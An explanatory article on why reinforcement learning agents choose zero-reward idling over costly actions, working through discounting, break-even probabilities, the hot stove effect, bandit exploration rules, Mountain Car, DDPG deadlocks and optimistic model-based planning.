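# Why reinforcement learning agents settle for zero reward when a costly action would earn more

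## Costs, rewards and the option of doing nothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. In many of these tasks the program can also do nothing without penalty, and programs sometimes settle on doing nothing even when an action that carries a penalty would earn more reward overall.

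A robot stands at one end of a corridor, 50 steps from a prize. Reaching the prize gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01, for example to account for battery use. The robot can also stand still for a reward of 0.

The robot's control program is the *agent*. Its position in the corridor is the *state*, and in each state it has two *actions*, step or stand. The *reward* is the number that follows an action: −0.01 for a step, 0 for standing, +1 for reaching the prize. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one full run of the task. A robot that always steps gets a return of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. A robot that always stands follows an *idle policy*, which takes no costly action and earns zero. Its episode ends in a *neutral outcome*, which is worse than reaching the prize but better than stepping without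 reaching it.

The penalty for walking is an *effort cost*, and it is *selective* because the robot can avoid it by standing still. A *uniform step cost* applies at every step, whether or not the robot moves. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses one in a small grid world with a cliff, where the agent gets +50 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling off the cliff and −1 in every other state, so it keeps losing reward if it delays.

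Agents find good policies in two main ways. Some learn *action values*, or Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Others use *policy gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that did better than a baseline, such as the average return so far. Either way, the agent must try walking before it can learn that walking is worthwhile. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose value it doesn't yet know. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. An agent that doesn't explore "may get stuck with a suboptimal behavior" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

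Exploration is hard in the corridor because the prize is a *sparse reward*, one that the agent receives only when it achieves the task. Exploring at random works well enough when nearly every action brings informative feedback. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) write in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that it almost never works with sparse rewards, because the agent has no local indication of how to improve. The corridor is arguably worse because the robot does get local feedback, and all of it favours standing still for the first 49 steps.

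### What discounting does to a distant prize

So far walking earns more than doing nothing, 0.50 against zero. Most training methods, though, use a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In the example Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers shorter routes.

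Call the discount factor $g$, the cost per step $c$, the number of steps $n$ and the prize $R$. The prize, seen from the start, is worth $g^n R$. The robot pays the first cost at once and each later one with one more step of delay, so the costs add up to $c + cg + cg^2 + \dots + cg^{n-1}$, which equals $c(1-g^n)/(1-g)$. The value of walking is the difference:

$$g^n R - \frac{c\,(1-g^n)}{1-g}$$

Walking earns more than idling when this number is above zero. For $R = 1$, $n = 50$ and $c = 0.01$, its value is as follows.

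| Discount factor | Prize, seen from the start | Costs, seen from the start | Value of walking | Longest walk still worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 99 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.39 | +0.21 | 68 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 34 steps |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot should stand still, even though the corridor and the prize are unchanged. The costs come early and the prize comes last, so discounting shrinks the prize far more than the costs. Walking is worthwhile only above a discount factor of about 0.976. The designer would have to raise the prize from 1 to about 2.4 to make it worthwhile at 0.95.

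It follows from the last column that, at 0.95, a robot that starts 34 steps from the prize should walk to it, but one that starts 50 steps away should never set out. The best policy therefore includes walking the last stretch of the corridor, but a robot that starts at the far end never uses that part of the policy because it stays where it is.

This result requires a cost. Without one, the value of walking is $g^n R$, which may be tiny but is never negative. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for tasks whose only reward is a pass or fail at the end. If the agent chooses among finitely many policies, one of them stays optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. That policy makes success as likely as possible and, among equally successful policies, keeps the successful runs short.

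How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the task. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives a toy example where the threshold is 10/11 (about 0.909), and notes that such thresholds are hard to estimate when the environment's dynamics aren't known in advance. Setting the discount factor too low can greatly reduce the total reward. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an agent that could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. At discount factors of 0.4 and below, it took the small reward every time and collected 792 in total. At 0.6 and above, it collected 33,000. At 0.5, its choice varied between the two.

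One reason to pick a low discount factor is that it can make learning easier. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) says that a factor below the threshold leads to the wrong policy, but also that a lower factor is likely to help algorithms when rewards are sparse. The corridor is a sparse-reward task, so a designer who lowered the factor without checking the costs could give a worthwhile walk a negative discounted return.

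The meaning of the discount factor also matters. Jensen lists three readings: earlier rewards really are worth more to the agent, the episode has a fixed chance of ending at each step, or the factor is only a tool for reducing noise in learning. Under the second reading, a factor of 0.95 means a 5% chance of ending at each step, so the robot has only about an 8% chance of reaching the prize, and standing still is sensible. Under the third, the corridor has no such risk, and the robot stands still because of a setting someone chose to make training easier.

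### When the attempt can fail

So far, the robot has reached the prize every time it tried. Suppose it now sometimes trips just before the end, after incurring the full cost of the walk. Ignoring discounting, if a try costs $C$ in total and succeeds with probability $p$, its expected return is $pR - C$, so trying is better than idling only when $pR$ exceeds $C$. The *break-even probability*, at which trying and idling have the same expected return, is $C/R$. In the corridor, $C$ is 0.50 and $R$ is 1, so the robot needs to succeed more than half the time for trying to be the better choice.

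An untrained robot might succeed on one try in ten. Its average return from trying is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and it does better to stand still. After plenty of practice the same robot might succeed nine times in ten, and then trying earns +0.4. The reward is identical in both cases, and so is the question of whether to walk, but the answers are opposite. This is awkward because $p$ depends on skill, and skill comes from practice. A robot that stops walking because $p$ is low keeps $p$ low. (It also has only an estimate of $p$, which a few unlucky early tries can push below the truth.)

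Jensen shows the same dependence in the cliff world. When the agent moves at random, squares beside the cliff have low value even if they are close to the goal, because the agent falls so often. With the same squares and rewards, every square has high value under the best policy.

The break-even calculation extends to cases where failure costs more than the effort. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use it to audit published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compare three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until a crash at the halfway point, and one in which the car stays parked. The break-even probability is the $p$ that solves

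$$\text{return(parked)} = p \times \text{return(success)} + (1-p) \times \text{return(crash)}$$

With zero for staying parked, $R - C$ for success and $-C$ for failure, the solution is again $C/R$.

Nine of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave enough detail to compare the rewards for crashing and staying parked. In seven of them, crashing scored higher, so a car that maximized those rewards would never choose to stay parked. In the other two, crashing scored lower, but not by much. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

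The eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards all adjusted the weights by hand until the algorithm learned something satisfactory. This process probably favours small crash penalties, because a car that doesn't move isn't satisfactory, but the audit doesn't test whether that is why the penalties were so lenient.

One argument for a smaller crash penalty is that, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, a heavy one might lead the algorithm to "correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough for driving" and get stuck at not moving. They respond that the right penalty for getting a beginner to practise depends on how well the beginner drives, whereas the true reward describes the task and shouldn't vary with the driver's skill. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.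 That seems right to me, and it applies to the corridor example too, where the novice robot's reluctance is no evidence that the prize is too small.

### Optimal idling and failed learning

An agent may therefore earn zero for either of two reasons. Idling may be optimal under the reward as written, meaning that no available policy has a higher return. Or there may be a better policy that the agent has not found or has not managed to learn, which is a learning failure. The novice robot is an example of the second case, even though standing still beats walking at its present level of skill, because a practised robot would earn +0.4 in the same corridor.

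A robot may stand still because it has failed to learn or because its rewards make standing still the best policy, and the behavior looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, one can calculate the return of a competent policy, or demonstrate one and add up its rewards, and compare the result with the return from idling, which here is zero. If the competent policy earns more, learning has failed, and the remedy is better exploration or training. If even the best policy that moves earns less, better exploration won't help, because an agent that explored thoroughly would still learn to stand still.

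The calculation has to use the same discount factor as training. This is easy to get wrong because researchers generally evaluate trained agents without discounting. For example, the robot that idles at a discount factor of 0.95 seems to be passing up a return of 0.50 when it is scored without discounting, and someone might spend weeks trying to fix its exploration. With the discount factor used in training, the walk is worth −0.11, so idling is optimal.

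A single policy that earns more than zero on average proves that idling is not optimal. If a competent-looking policy earns less than zero, a better one might still earn more than zero. Concluding that idling is optimal therefore requires either an exact calculation, as in the corridor, or some confidence that the tested policy was close to the best possible.

Optimal idling can be a design fault or a correct result. The reward alone can't settle which, so somebody has to say which outcome they prefer. Knox and colleagues recommend taking two sequences of events that people would readily rank and checking that the returns put them in the same order. If standing still earns the robot a higher return, but its owner would gladly use the battery charge to get the prize, the reward is wrong. The robot is right to stay where it is if the prize isn't worth the charge.

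Demonstrations are useful when nobody can calculate the best return. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trains a controller to swing up a pole on a moving cart and hold it there. In one experiment, the cost was 0.01 per step by default and lower in the goal area, with nothing to guide the controller there. One run out of five never reached the goal area in 300 episodes, and its policy never got below the default cost. In a further experiment, the researchers added one episode from a known good policy to the starting data. Such an episode shows that a policy can do better than the default cost, so a run that stays at the default has failed to learn.

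A learning failure can occur because the agent never finds good behaviour or because it finds it but fails to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguishes these causes by comparing an agent's best 5% of episodes with the average performance of its learned policy. A large gap suggests a failure to learn from good experience, while a small one points to exploration. Across a range of games and simulated robots, the best episodes were typically two to three times better than the learned policy.

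One of the games was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard example of sparse reward. In Berseth's runs, an agent that learned action values generated many high-scoring episodes, but its learned policy stayed near zero. Finding the reward was therefore not the main obstacle, at least in those runs. This differs from the usual explanation, given by Aubret and colleagues, that agents fail at the game because they never find the rewards. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the scores of the agents tested, but it also widened the gap between what they had found and what they had learned.

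This comparison needs care when the costly action is a gamble. If a lottery ticket costs 0.5 and has a one in ten chance of paying 1, the best 5% of purchases each make a profit of 0.5, but the average purchase loses 0.4, so the best policy is not to buy. To account for luck, Berseth also tests games without randomness, where replaying the best sequence of actions reproduces its score. When outcomes are random, a good episode is evidence against idling only if the policy that produced it averages above zero over many episodes.

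## A sure zero against a gamble worth more

The corridor combines distance, discounting and skill. A choice between two options can leave only luck. One option always pays 0. The other is a gamble that pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, so it is worth +1 per trial on average. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, call this kind of problem a *one-armed bandit*, after an old name for a slot machine: one option has an unknown random payoff and the other pays a known fixed amount. (A language model that can either answer or say "I don't know" faces a similar choice.)

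The best policy is to gamble every time, so a learner that settles at zero has failed to learn. Suppose the learner doesn't know the odds and takes the gamble until its average payoff falls below zero, then switches to the sure option for good.

### How many learners end at zero

The average is negative exactly when the running total is negative, so we can follow the total instead. The total starts at 0, and the learner leaves when it reaches −1. Let $p$ be the chance that the total ever falls one point below its current level.

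Half of all learners lose the first trial and leave at once. The other half win and have a total of 3, so they leave only if the total later drops by four points. Losses come one point at a time, which means the total has to pass through 2, 1 and 0 on its way to −1. Each of those one-point drops has the same chance $p$, because the odds never change, and all four together have chance $p^4$. Therefore

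$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p^4$$

Rearranging gives $(p-1)(p^3+p^2+p-1)=0$, whose solutions from 0 to 1 are $p = 1$ and $p \approx 0.544$. The smaller one is correct because the chance of leaving within a given number of trials starts at 0 and rises with the number of trials, but the equation prevents it from exceeding the smaller solution.

So about 54% of learners end at zero, and nearly all of them leave after the first trial. Of the learners that win the first trial, fewer than 9% ever leave, because the total rises by 1 per trial on average and soon gets too high for a losing streak to bring it down.

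An optimistic starting estimate helps if it still counts after the first real payoff. If that payoff replaces the estimate, the share of learners that end at zero stays at 54%. Suppose instead that the learner begins with a credit of $k$ points, as if it had already won them. One imaginary win, for example, gives a credit of 3. The learner's total must then fall by $k+1$ points before it stops gambling, so the share that ends at zero is $p^{k+1}$.

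The other remedy is to make the learner try the gamble $n$ times before it may leave. A learner whose total is negative after $n$ trials leaves then. A learner with a total of $s \ge 0$ continues, and later leaves with probability $p^{s+1}$. Adding up these cases, weighted by how likely each total is, gives the lower half of the table.

| Rule | Share ending at zero |
|---|---|
| No credit, free to leave after one trial | 54.4% |
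| Credit of 1 point | 29.6% |
| Credit of 2 points | 16.1% |
| Credit of 3 points | 8.7% |
| Credit of 6 points | 1.4% |
| 2 compulsory trials | 33.4% |
| 5 compulsory trials | 21.7% |
| 10 compulsory trials | 7.7% |
| 20 compulsory trials | 1.6% |

A credit of 3 points does about as well as 10 compulsory trials, but the learner loses far fewer points when the gamble is bad. If the gamble paid −3 or +1 with equal chance, a learner would lose 10 points on average over 10 compulsory trials. With a credit of 3, it would lose at most 6, because it would stop gambling as soon as its losses exceeded the credit.

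### The hot stove effect

A learner that overestimates the gamble keeps taking it and corrects the mistake from further payoffs, but one that underestimates it stops and gets no more payoffs to learn from. In the example, the learners that keep gambling end up close to the true value of +1, while most of those that stop keep an estimate of −1. The average estimate across all learners settles at about −0.05.

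Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They were studying how organizations learn, and offered the effect as an alternative to explanations based on a cautious character or culture. An organization that repeats whatever has worked will tend to drop risky and novel options that start badly. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but also makes the organization more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

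Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) formalized the idea, showing that a learner with no dislike of risk can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff and symmetric outcomes. The preference can reverse when the gamble usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot, since a short run of trials then tends to look better than the gamble's true average. The model also predicts more risk taking when learners see the payoffs they passed up. This fits the mechanism, because a learner that had left the +3/−1 gamble but could still watch its results would soon see their average turn positive.

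*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that learners still underestimate an option on average if they sample it less after a bad start instead of leaving for good. In one example, the payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it's negative. After a first average of +1, the ten new payoffs lower the expected final average to 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, the single new payoff raises it only to −2/3. The mean final average across all learners is −0.14, and 59% of learners end with a negative average. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more and shrinks as samples accumulate.

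Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which start with a probability distribution over what options are worth (the *prior*) and update it correctly after each payoff. More than half of them also underestimate, in the sense that they end with a belief below the average of the prior, provided that payoffs and prior are both normally distributed and better first impressions lead to larger samples. With the same plan of two payoffs followed by ten or one, the share was 53.4% in one simulation and 57.7% in another with noisier payoffs. Half of the options really are below the prior average, so the excess is only a few percentage points.

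The beliefs of these Bayesian learners are unbiased on average. Low beliefs are more common, but they rest on few observations and so stay close to the prior, while high beliefs rest on many and can move further from it. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that systematic errors like this skew can arise even when learners process their information perfectly and know how their own choices produced it.

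### When leaving early is the right decision

The calculations so far have used odds the learner doesn't know. Suppose it knows that the gamble pays +3 or −1, but not how often. If a win has probability $q$, a trial earns $3q - (1-q) = 4q - 1$ on average, so the gamble breaks even at $q = 1/4$. A Bayesian learner that starts with every value of $q$ equally likely estimates $q$ as $(W+1)/(n+2)$ after $W$ wins in $n$ trials. After one loss, its estimate is 1/3, so it expects another trial to earn +0.33. After two losses it expects zero, and after three it expects −0.20.

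If this learner leaves as soon as it expects the next trial to earn less than zero, its prior acts as one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, a credit of 2 points. The share ending at zero is therefore 16%. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists this prior alongside the Jeffreys and Haldane priors, which statisticians also consider non-informative. Under the same leaving rule, the Jeffreys prior gives a credit of 1 and a share of 30%, and the Haldane prior gives a credit of 0 and a share of 54%. The choice among supposedly neutral priors can therefore more than triple the share ending at zero.

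A learner that plans ahead also counts what it may learn from a trial. After three losses, another trial loses 0.20 on average. It has a 1/5 chance of winning, which would raise the estimate of $q$ to 1/3 and make each later trial worth +0.33. With $r$ rounds left afterwards, the chance of those later gains is worth about $r/15$. The learner should therefore try again if more than three rounds would remain afterwards, and leave if fewer than three would.

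A higher fee per trial justifies quitting sooner. With a fee of 0.80, the gamble is still worth +0.20 at its true odds. But after a single loss, another try looks worth −0.47, and possible later gains make up for that only if at least five more rounds follow.

Discounting has a similar effect to a shortage of rounds. The exact solution to the classical discounted problem is the *Gittins index*. According to *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026), this is the highest discounted average reward that an option can yield if the learner stops at the best moment. The learner should keep gambling while the index is above zero. For any discount factor below 1, a long enough run of early losses pushes the index below zero, and a gamble that wins half the time will sometimes produce such a run. Even an optimal learner can therefore permanently abandon a good gamble. Economists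 call this *incomplete learning*, and *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) studies it.

This reply defends the decision to leave, but the learner still ends at zero while a better policy exists. When many learners share their results, decisions that make sense for each of them can leave the group much worse off. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model a series of people who each make a few choices between two uncertain options and a "skip" that gives zero reward. Trying an option subtracts a small amount from the reward, and everyone sees all earlier results. Each person plans optimally for their own few rounds, yet for any fixed number of rounds per person there is a positive chance that the group gives up on the better option. This happens because nobody finds it worth giving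 up reward for information that would mostly help those who come later.

### Exploration and exploitation

After a loss, taking the sure zero is *exploitation*, meaning the learner uses its current estimates to get the best immediate reward. The learner could instead explore by trying the gamble again, which risks a point to improve the estimate. With too little exploration, 54% of learners miss out on the gamble's average of 1 point in every later round. But if the gamble really is bad, a learner that explores too much keeps losing points on it.

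Random exploration solves this only slowly. If a learner picks an option at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ and loses its first gamble, it will retry the gamble by chance only about three times in the first thousand rounds. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove that when random exploration shrinks over time, a learner choosing between a sure 0 and a +1/−1 gamble ends up choosing the zero almost always, although the two are worth the same. In a simulation where the gamble was worth 0.1 on average, the preference for the zero still lasted a long time. It eventually disappears in such cases because the random retries never stop entirely.

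An *upper-confidence rule* explores more deliberately. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and picks the option with the highest sum. The standard version, UCB1, as Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, give it, scores an option in round $t$ as

$$\text{average payoff so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The sure option needs no bonus here because its payoff is known, so its score is 0. After a loss in round 1, the gamble scores −1 + 1.18 = +0.18 in round 2, and the learner tries again. After three straight losses it scores −0.04 in round 4 and the learner takes the zero. But the bonus grows while the learner waits, and in round 5 the score is back above zero. If the losses continued, the next tries would come in rounds 8, 13, 21 and 34. A gamble that never won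 would cost only 14 points in a thousand rounds, while a good one would almost certainly have won by then. (The usual guarantees for UCB1 assume payoffs between 0 and 1. Payoffs spread over 4 points call for a bonus four times as large, which would make the learner more persistent.)

In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for medical trials in 1933, the Bayesian learner draws one value of $q$ at random from its current distribution in each round and acts as if that value were true. Here it gambles when the drawn value is above 1/4. If it starts with every value equally likely, it gambles in the first round with probability 3/4. A win on the first gamble raises the probability to 94%. After $n$ straight losses from the start, the probability is $(3/4)^{n+1}$, which is 56% after one loss, 32% after three and 4% after ten. While the learner takes the zero, its distribution doesn't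 change, so the chance of gambling stays the same in every round and eventually it always gambles again.

The bonus in UCB1 has to keep growing. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that a fixed amount of optimism always leaves some chance of abandoning the better option almost entirely. More optimism shrinks that chance exponentially, just as each point of credit in the table multiplies the share by 0.544, but the chance never reaches zero. They show that optimism which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds is enough.

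UCB1 and Thompson sampling both leave the hot stove effect in the estimates themselves. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that average payoffs are too low in expectation under a broad class of rules that favour options with better results, including both of these methods. In their simulations, the bias in the best option's estimate soon vanished under an upper-confidence rule but persisted under pure exploitation. Wang and colleagues find a general trade-off in which more exploration reduces the bias but gives up more reward along the way.

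## A car and a pendulum whose motors cost energy

The gambler in the last section could win on a single trial, but in many control tasks the reward comes only after a long run of well-chosen actions, each of which is penalized. A standard small example is Continuous Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley.

### A car too weak for its hill

The current definition of the task is in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a page from the documentation of a widely used library of test environments. The car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley. At each step, the agent chooses a force $a$ between −1 (full left) and +1 (full right), and the velocity $v$ and position $x$ change as follows:

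$$v \leftarrow v + 0.0015\,a - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

The term with $a$ is the engine and the cosine term is gravity. On the steepest part of the slope, gravity pulls back with 0.0025 and the engine can push with only 0.0015, so the car can't drive straight up. If it starts from rest at the bottom (position −0.52) and pushes right at full force, it gets to about −0.05 before rolling back, short of the goal at 0.45. To reach the goal, the car has to rock back and forth, gaining a little speed on each swing.

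Each step subtracts $0.1a^2$ from the reward, where $a$ is the force applied, so standing still incurs no penalty. Reaching the goal adds 100. The episode ends at the goal or after 999 steps. Because the penalty depends on the square of the force, using half the force for twice as many steps halves the total penalty.

Action penalties over a full episode total at most 999 × 0.1 = 99.9, so any episode that reaches the goal has an undiscounted return of at least 0.1. Good driving earns far more. An earlier description of the task, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, defines success as a return above 90, and a car that reached the top after 100 steps at full force would earn exactly 90. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, that climb is worth about 30. A car that stays idle in the valley has therefore failed to learn the optimal behavior.

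If an untrained agent picks each force uniformly at random, the average of $a^2$ is 1/3, and the penalty over a full episode is 999 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 33. If successes come near the end of the episode, random driving earns more than idling on average only when it succeeds in more than a third of episodes. Successes halfway through would reduce the penalty and lower the break-even probability to about 29%.

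Random driving rarely gets the car to the top. Each random push adds a little energy on average, but 999 of them together supply less than a quarter of what the car needs. A rough estimate that treats the valley as a spring gives a success rate of one or two episodes in a hundred, which makes the average return about −31.

Gym's description warns that an agent slow to find the hilltop will learn "that it is better not to move" and then never get there. The same page notes that the reward is unusual, since most published work had rewarded the fastest possible climb.

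### Effort costs also shrink the exploration

The cost affects the agent's exploration as well as its current preference for standing still. Otherwise, an agent that explores at random should still reach the hilltop now and then.

A policy gradient method for continuous actions commonly draws each force from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and spread (standard deviation) $s$, and training adjusts both. The mean is the force the agent currently favours, and the spread is its exploration. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so the expected cost per step is

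$$0.1\,(m^2 + s^2)$$

The cost rises with $m$ at a rate of $0.2m$ and with $s$ at a rate of $0.2s$. Until an episode reaches the top, only this cost distinguishes one episode from another. Training therefore makes small forces more likely by reducing both the mean and the spread. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each update multiplies both by $1 - 0.2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, they shrink by 2% per update and halve after about 34 updates.

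The spread shrinks more slowly in programs that learn its logarithm, as many do to keep it positive. If it starts with the same variance as uniform random driving, it takes about 225 updates to halve. It still shrinks, though, and nothing in the reward counteracts this before the first success.

Halving the spread $s$ of the random pushes cuts the energy they supply to a quarter, because that energy is proportional to $s^2$. Under the spring estimate, the chance of reaching the top then falls from about one in a hundred to less than one in a million. The energy penalty per episode also falls to a quarter, so the agent is improving by the only measure it has, the reward it receives.

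One more try would probably have helped the gambler who left after an early loss, because the gamble won half the time. The car's agent loses the ability to try, because once the car barely moves and the agent's actions vary little, it will almost never reach the hilltop by chance.

A common remedy is to reward randomness with an *entropy bonus*. For a normal distribution with spread $s$, this amounts to adding $\alpha \ln s$ to the reward, for some weight $\alpha$. The spread then settles at $s = \sqrt{5\alpha}$, where the bonus and the cost balance, instead of shrinking to zero. This keeps the car jittering, but in no particular direction. Setting $\alpha$ to about 0.07 matches uniform random driving, which rarely gets the car up the hill.

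### Still stuck after finding the reward

The designer could also take the noise out of the learner's control. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm from 2015, does this by training one neural network, the *actor*, to output a single action for each state, and adding random noise from a separate source while the agent collects experience. A second network, the *critic*, estimates action values. To improve the actor, DDPG computes how the critic's estimate changes near the actor's chosen action and shifts the action in the direction that increases the estimate.

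With this arrangement, effort costs can't shrink the noise, and the agent may go on finding the reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, showed that the agent can still fail to learn. Their test task is very easy and has no costs. The agent starts at one end of a line, and any step to the left earns a reward and ends the episode. DDPG with its usual noise solved the task in 94% of runs. When the researchers instead replaced one action in ten with a random one, giving every episode at least a 5% chance of success on its first step, about 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps.

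In all the failed runs, the actor had come to move right at full strength in every state, although the training data kept including rewarded steps to the left. Matheron and colleagues traced the failure through three stages:

1. Before the first reward, training still changes the networks, and the actor quickly drifts to one extreme, always left or always right.
2. If it has drifted right, the critic learns that a step to the left is worth 1 and that everything else is worth 0. Steps to the right are worth nothing because the critic assumes that the actor will carry on to the right afterwards.
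3. Around the actor's chosen action, the critic's estimate is now flat. A flat estimate has no uphill direction, so the actor doesn't change, and neither does the critic.

Runs that found the first reward within 50 steps always succeeded, while only 87% of those that hadn't found it after 1,600 steps did. In a further test, a perfect policy collected all the data from step 20,000 onwards, but runs that were already stuck stayed stuck. More exploration would not have helped these runs, because they were failing to learn from good experience, as in Berseth's runs of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

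The actor drifted right in about half of all runs, but only 1% ended in this deadlock, because a neural network usually smooths the jump between 0 and 1 into a slope that leads the actor back. Two changes removed the failures. One was to sample 100 actions and train the actor towards the one the critic rated highest, which works because the samples can reach beyond the flat region. The other was to use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose actor outputs a distribution of actions and receives an entropy bonus.

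Matheron and colleagues' toy task has no effort cost. Adding a cost of $0.1a^2$ would replace the flat region with a gentle slope towards zero force. The actor would follow that slope until it applied no force, where the slope is zero again.

### A pendulum with a charge for torque

Agents that learn from rewards alone must reach the goal by chance before they can aim for it. *Model-based* agents also learn to predict how the world responds to their actions, and use the predictions to plan. If such an agent knows which states give reward, it can aim for a goal it has never reached. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) showed that a small penalty for effort can stop these agents from reaching the goal too.

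Their main test is a pendulum that starts hanging straight down. A motor at the pivot can apply a torque between −1 and +1, and the agent has 400 steps to swing the pendulum up and hold it there. The reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{state}} - \rho\, c_{\text{action}}$$

The state reward is 1 when the pendulum is within about 18 degrees of upright and nearly still, and falls quickly to zero outside that range. The action cost is zero for torques up to 0.1 and rises towards 1 for larger ones. The weight $\rho$ scales this cost. At $\rho = 0.2$, the weighted cost over a 400-step episode is at most 80, so a policy that holds the pendulum up for more than 80 steps earns more than idling, however much torque it uses.

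Curi and colleagues compared three ways of planning with a model that estimates its own uncertainty, such as an *ensemble* of five neural networks trained on the same experience. The networks' predictions differ where data are scarce.

- *Greedy planning* picks the policy with the best average return across everything the model considers plausible.
- *Thompson sampling* picks one of the networks at random at the start of each episode and plans as if it were correct.
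- *H-UCRL*, short for Hallucinated Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning and the method they proposed, plans with the most favourable dynamics that the uncertainty allows.

| Weight on action cost | Greedy planning | Thompson sampling | H-UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swings up | Swings up | Swings up |
| 0.1 | Swings up in some runs | At best one run in five | Swings up |
| 0.2 | Stays down | Stays down | Swings up |

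Random variation in the greedy plans was enough to discover the swing-up when torque was not penalized, but a penalty discouraged that variation. H-UCRL's success at a penalty of 0.2 also shows that a better policy than idling existed, so the other two methods had failed to learn it.

An example with invented numbers shows why averaging over plausible models favours idling. Suppose a swing-up plan would earn 200 under one in twenty of the models and nothing under the rest, with a torque penalty of 15 in every case. Its average return is 10 − 15 = −5, so the greedy planner leaves the motor off. Under the most favourable model its return is 200 − 15 = 185, so an optimistic planner tries it.

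Once the motor is off, the new data gives no reason to change the model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) connects this to a problem that control theorists analysed in the 1970s. Data collected by one policy can only show how the world responds to that policy's actions. If the pendulum only hangs, the model learns to predict hanging perfectly, and hanging may well be the best plan under that model. The policy then keeps producing data that fits the model, so more of the same data can't correct either one.

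### How H-UCRL plans with favourable dynamics

Searching directly through every plausible model for the best one is intractable in general. Curi and colleagues' contribution was a way to turn that search into an ordinary planning problem, by giving the planner some imaginary controls. The method repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the experience so far. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it gives an average prediction $\mu(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ about it.
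2. Treat any next state within $\beta\sigma$ of the average as plausible, where $\beta$ is a number that the designer chooses. A larger $\beta$ means more optimism.
3. Add an imaginary control $\eta$ between −1 and +1 for each number that describes the state. The planner's simulated world then follows

$$s_{\text{next}} = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta$$

4. Let the planner choose the real torques and the imaginary controls together to get the highest return. The imaginary controls are free of charge.
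5. Apply only the real torques to the real pendulum, record what happens and return to step 1.

Suppose the model predicts that a push will raise the pendulum by 10 degrees, give or take 4. The planner can assume any rise from 6 to 14 degrees, and will generally pick whichever helps most. It can do this at every step, so small favourable assumptions add up to a plan that reaches the top. In the pendulum test, H-UCRL had already planned a swing-up under such assumptions in the first episode.

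The real pendulum usually doesn't follow the imagined route at first. But the attempt collects data along the way, which reduces the model's uncertainty there and limits how much the imaginary controls can change its predictions. After a few episodes, either the route works or the model no longer predicts that it will. Higher action costs led H-UCRL to use smaller torques and take longer to find the swing-up.

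The imaginary controls make planning harder. A pendulum has one real control, and its state consists of an angle and a speed, so the planner has to choose three numbers per step instead of one. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, it has to choose 23 instead of 6.

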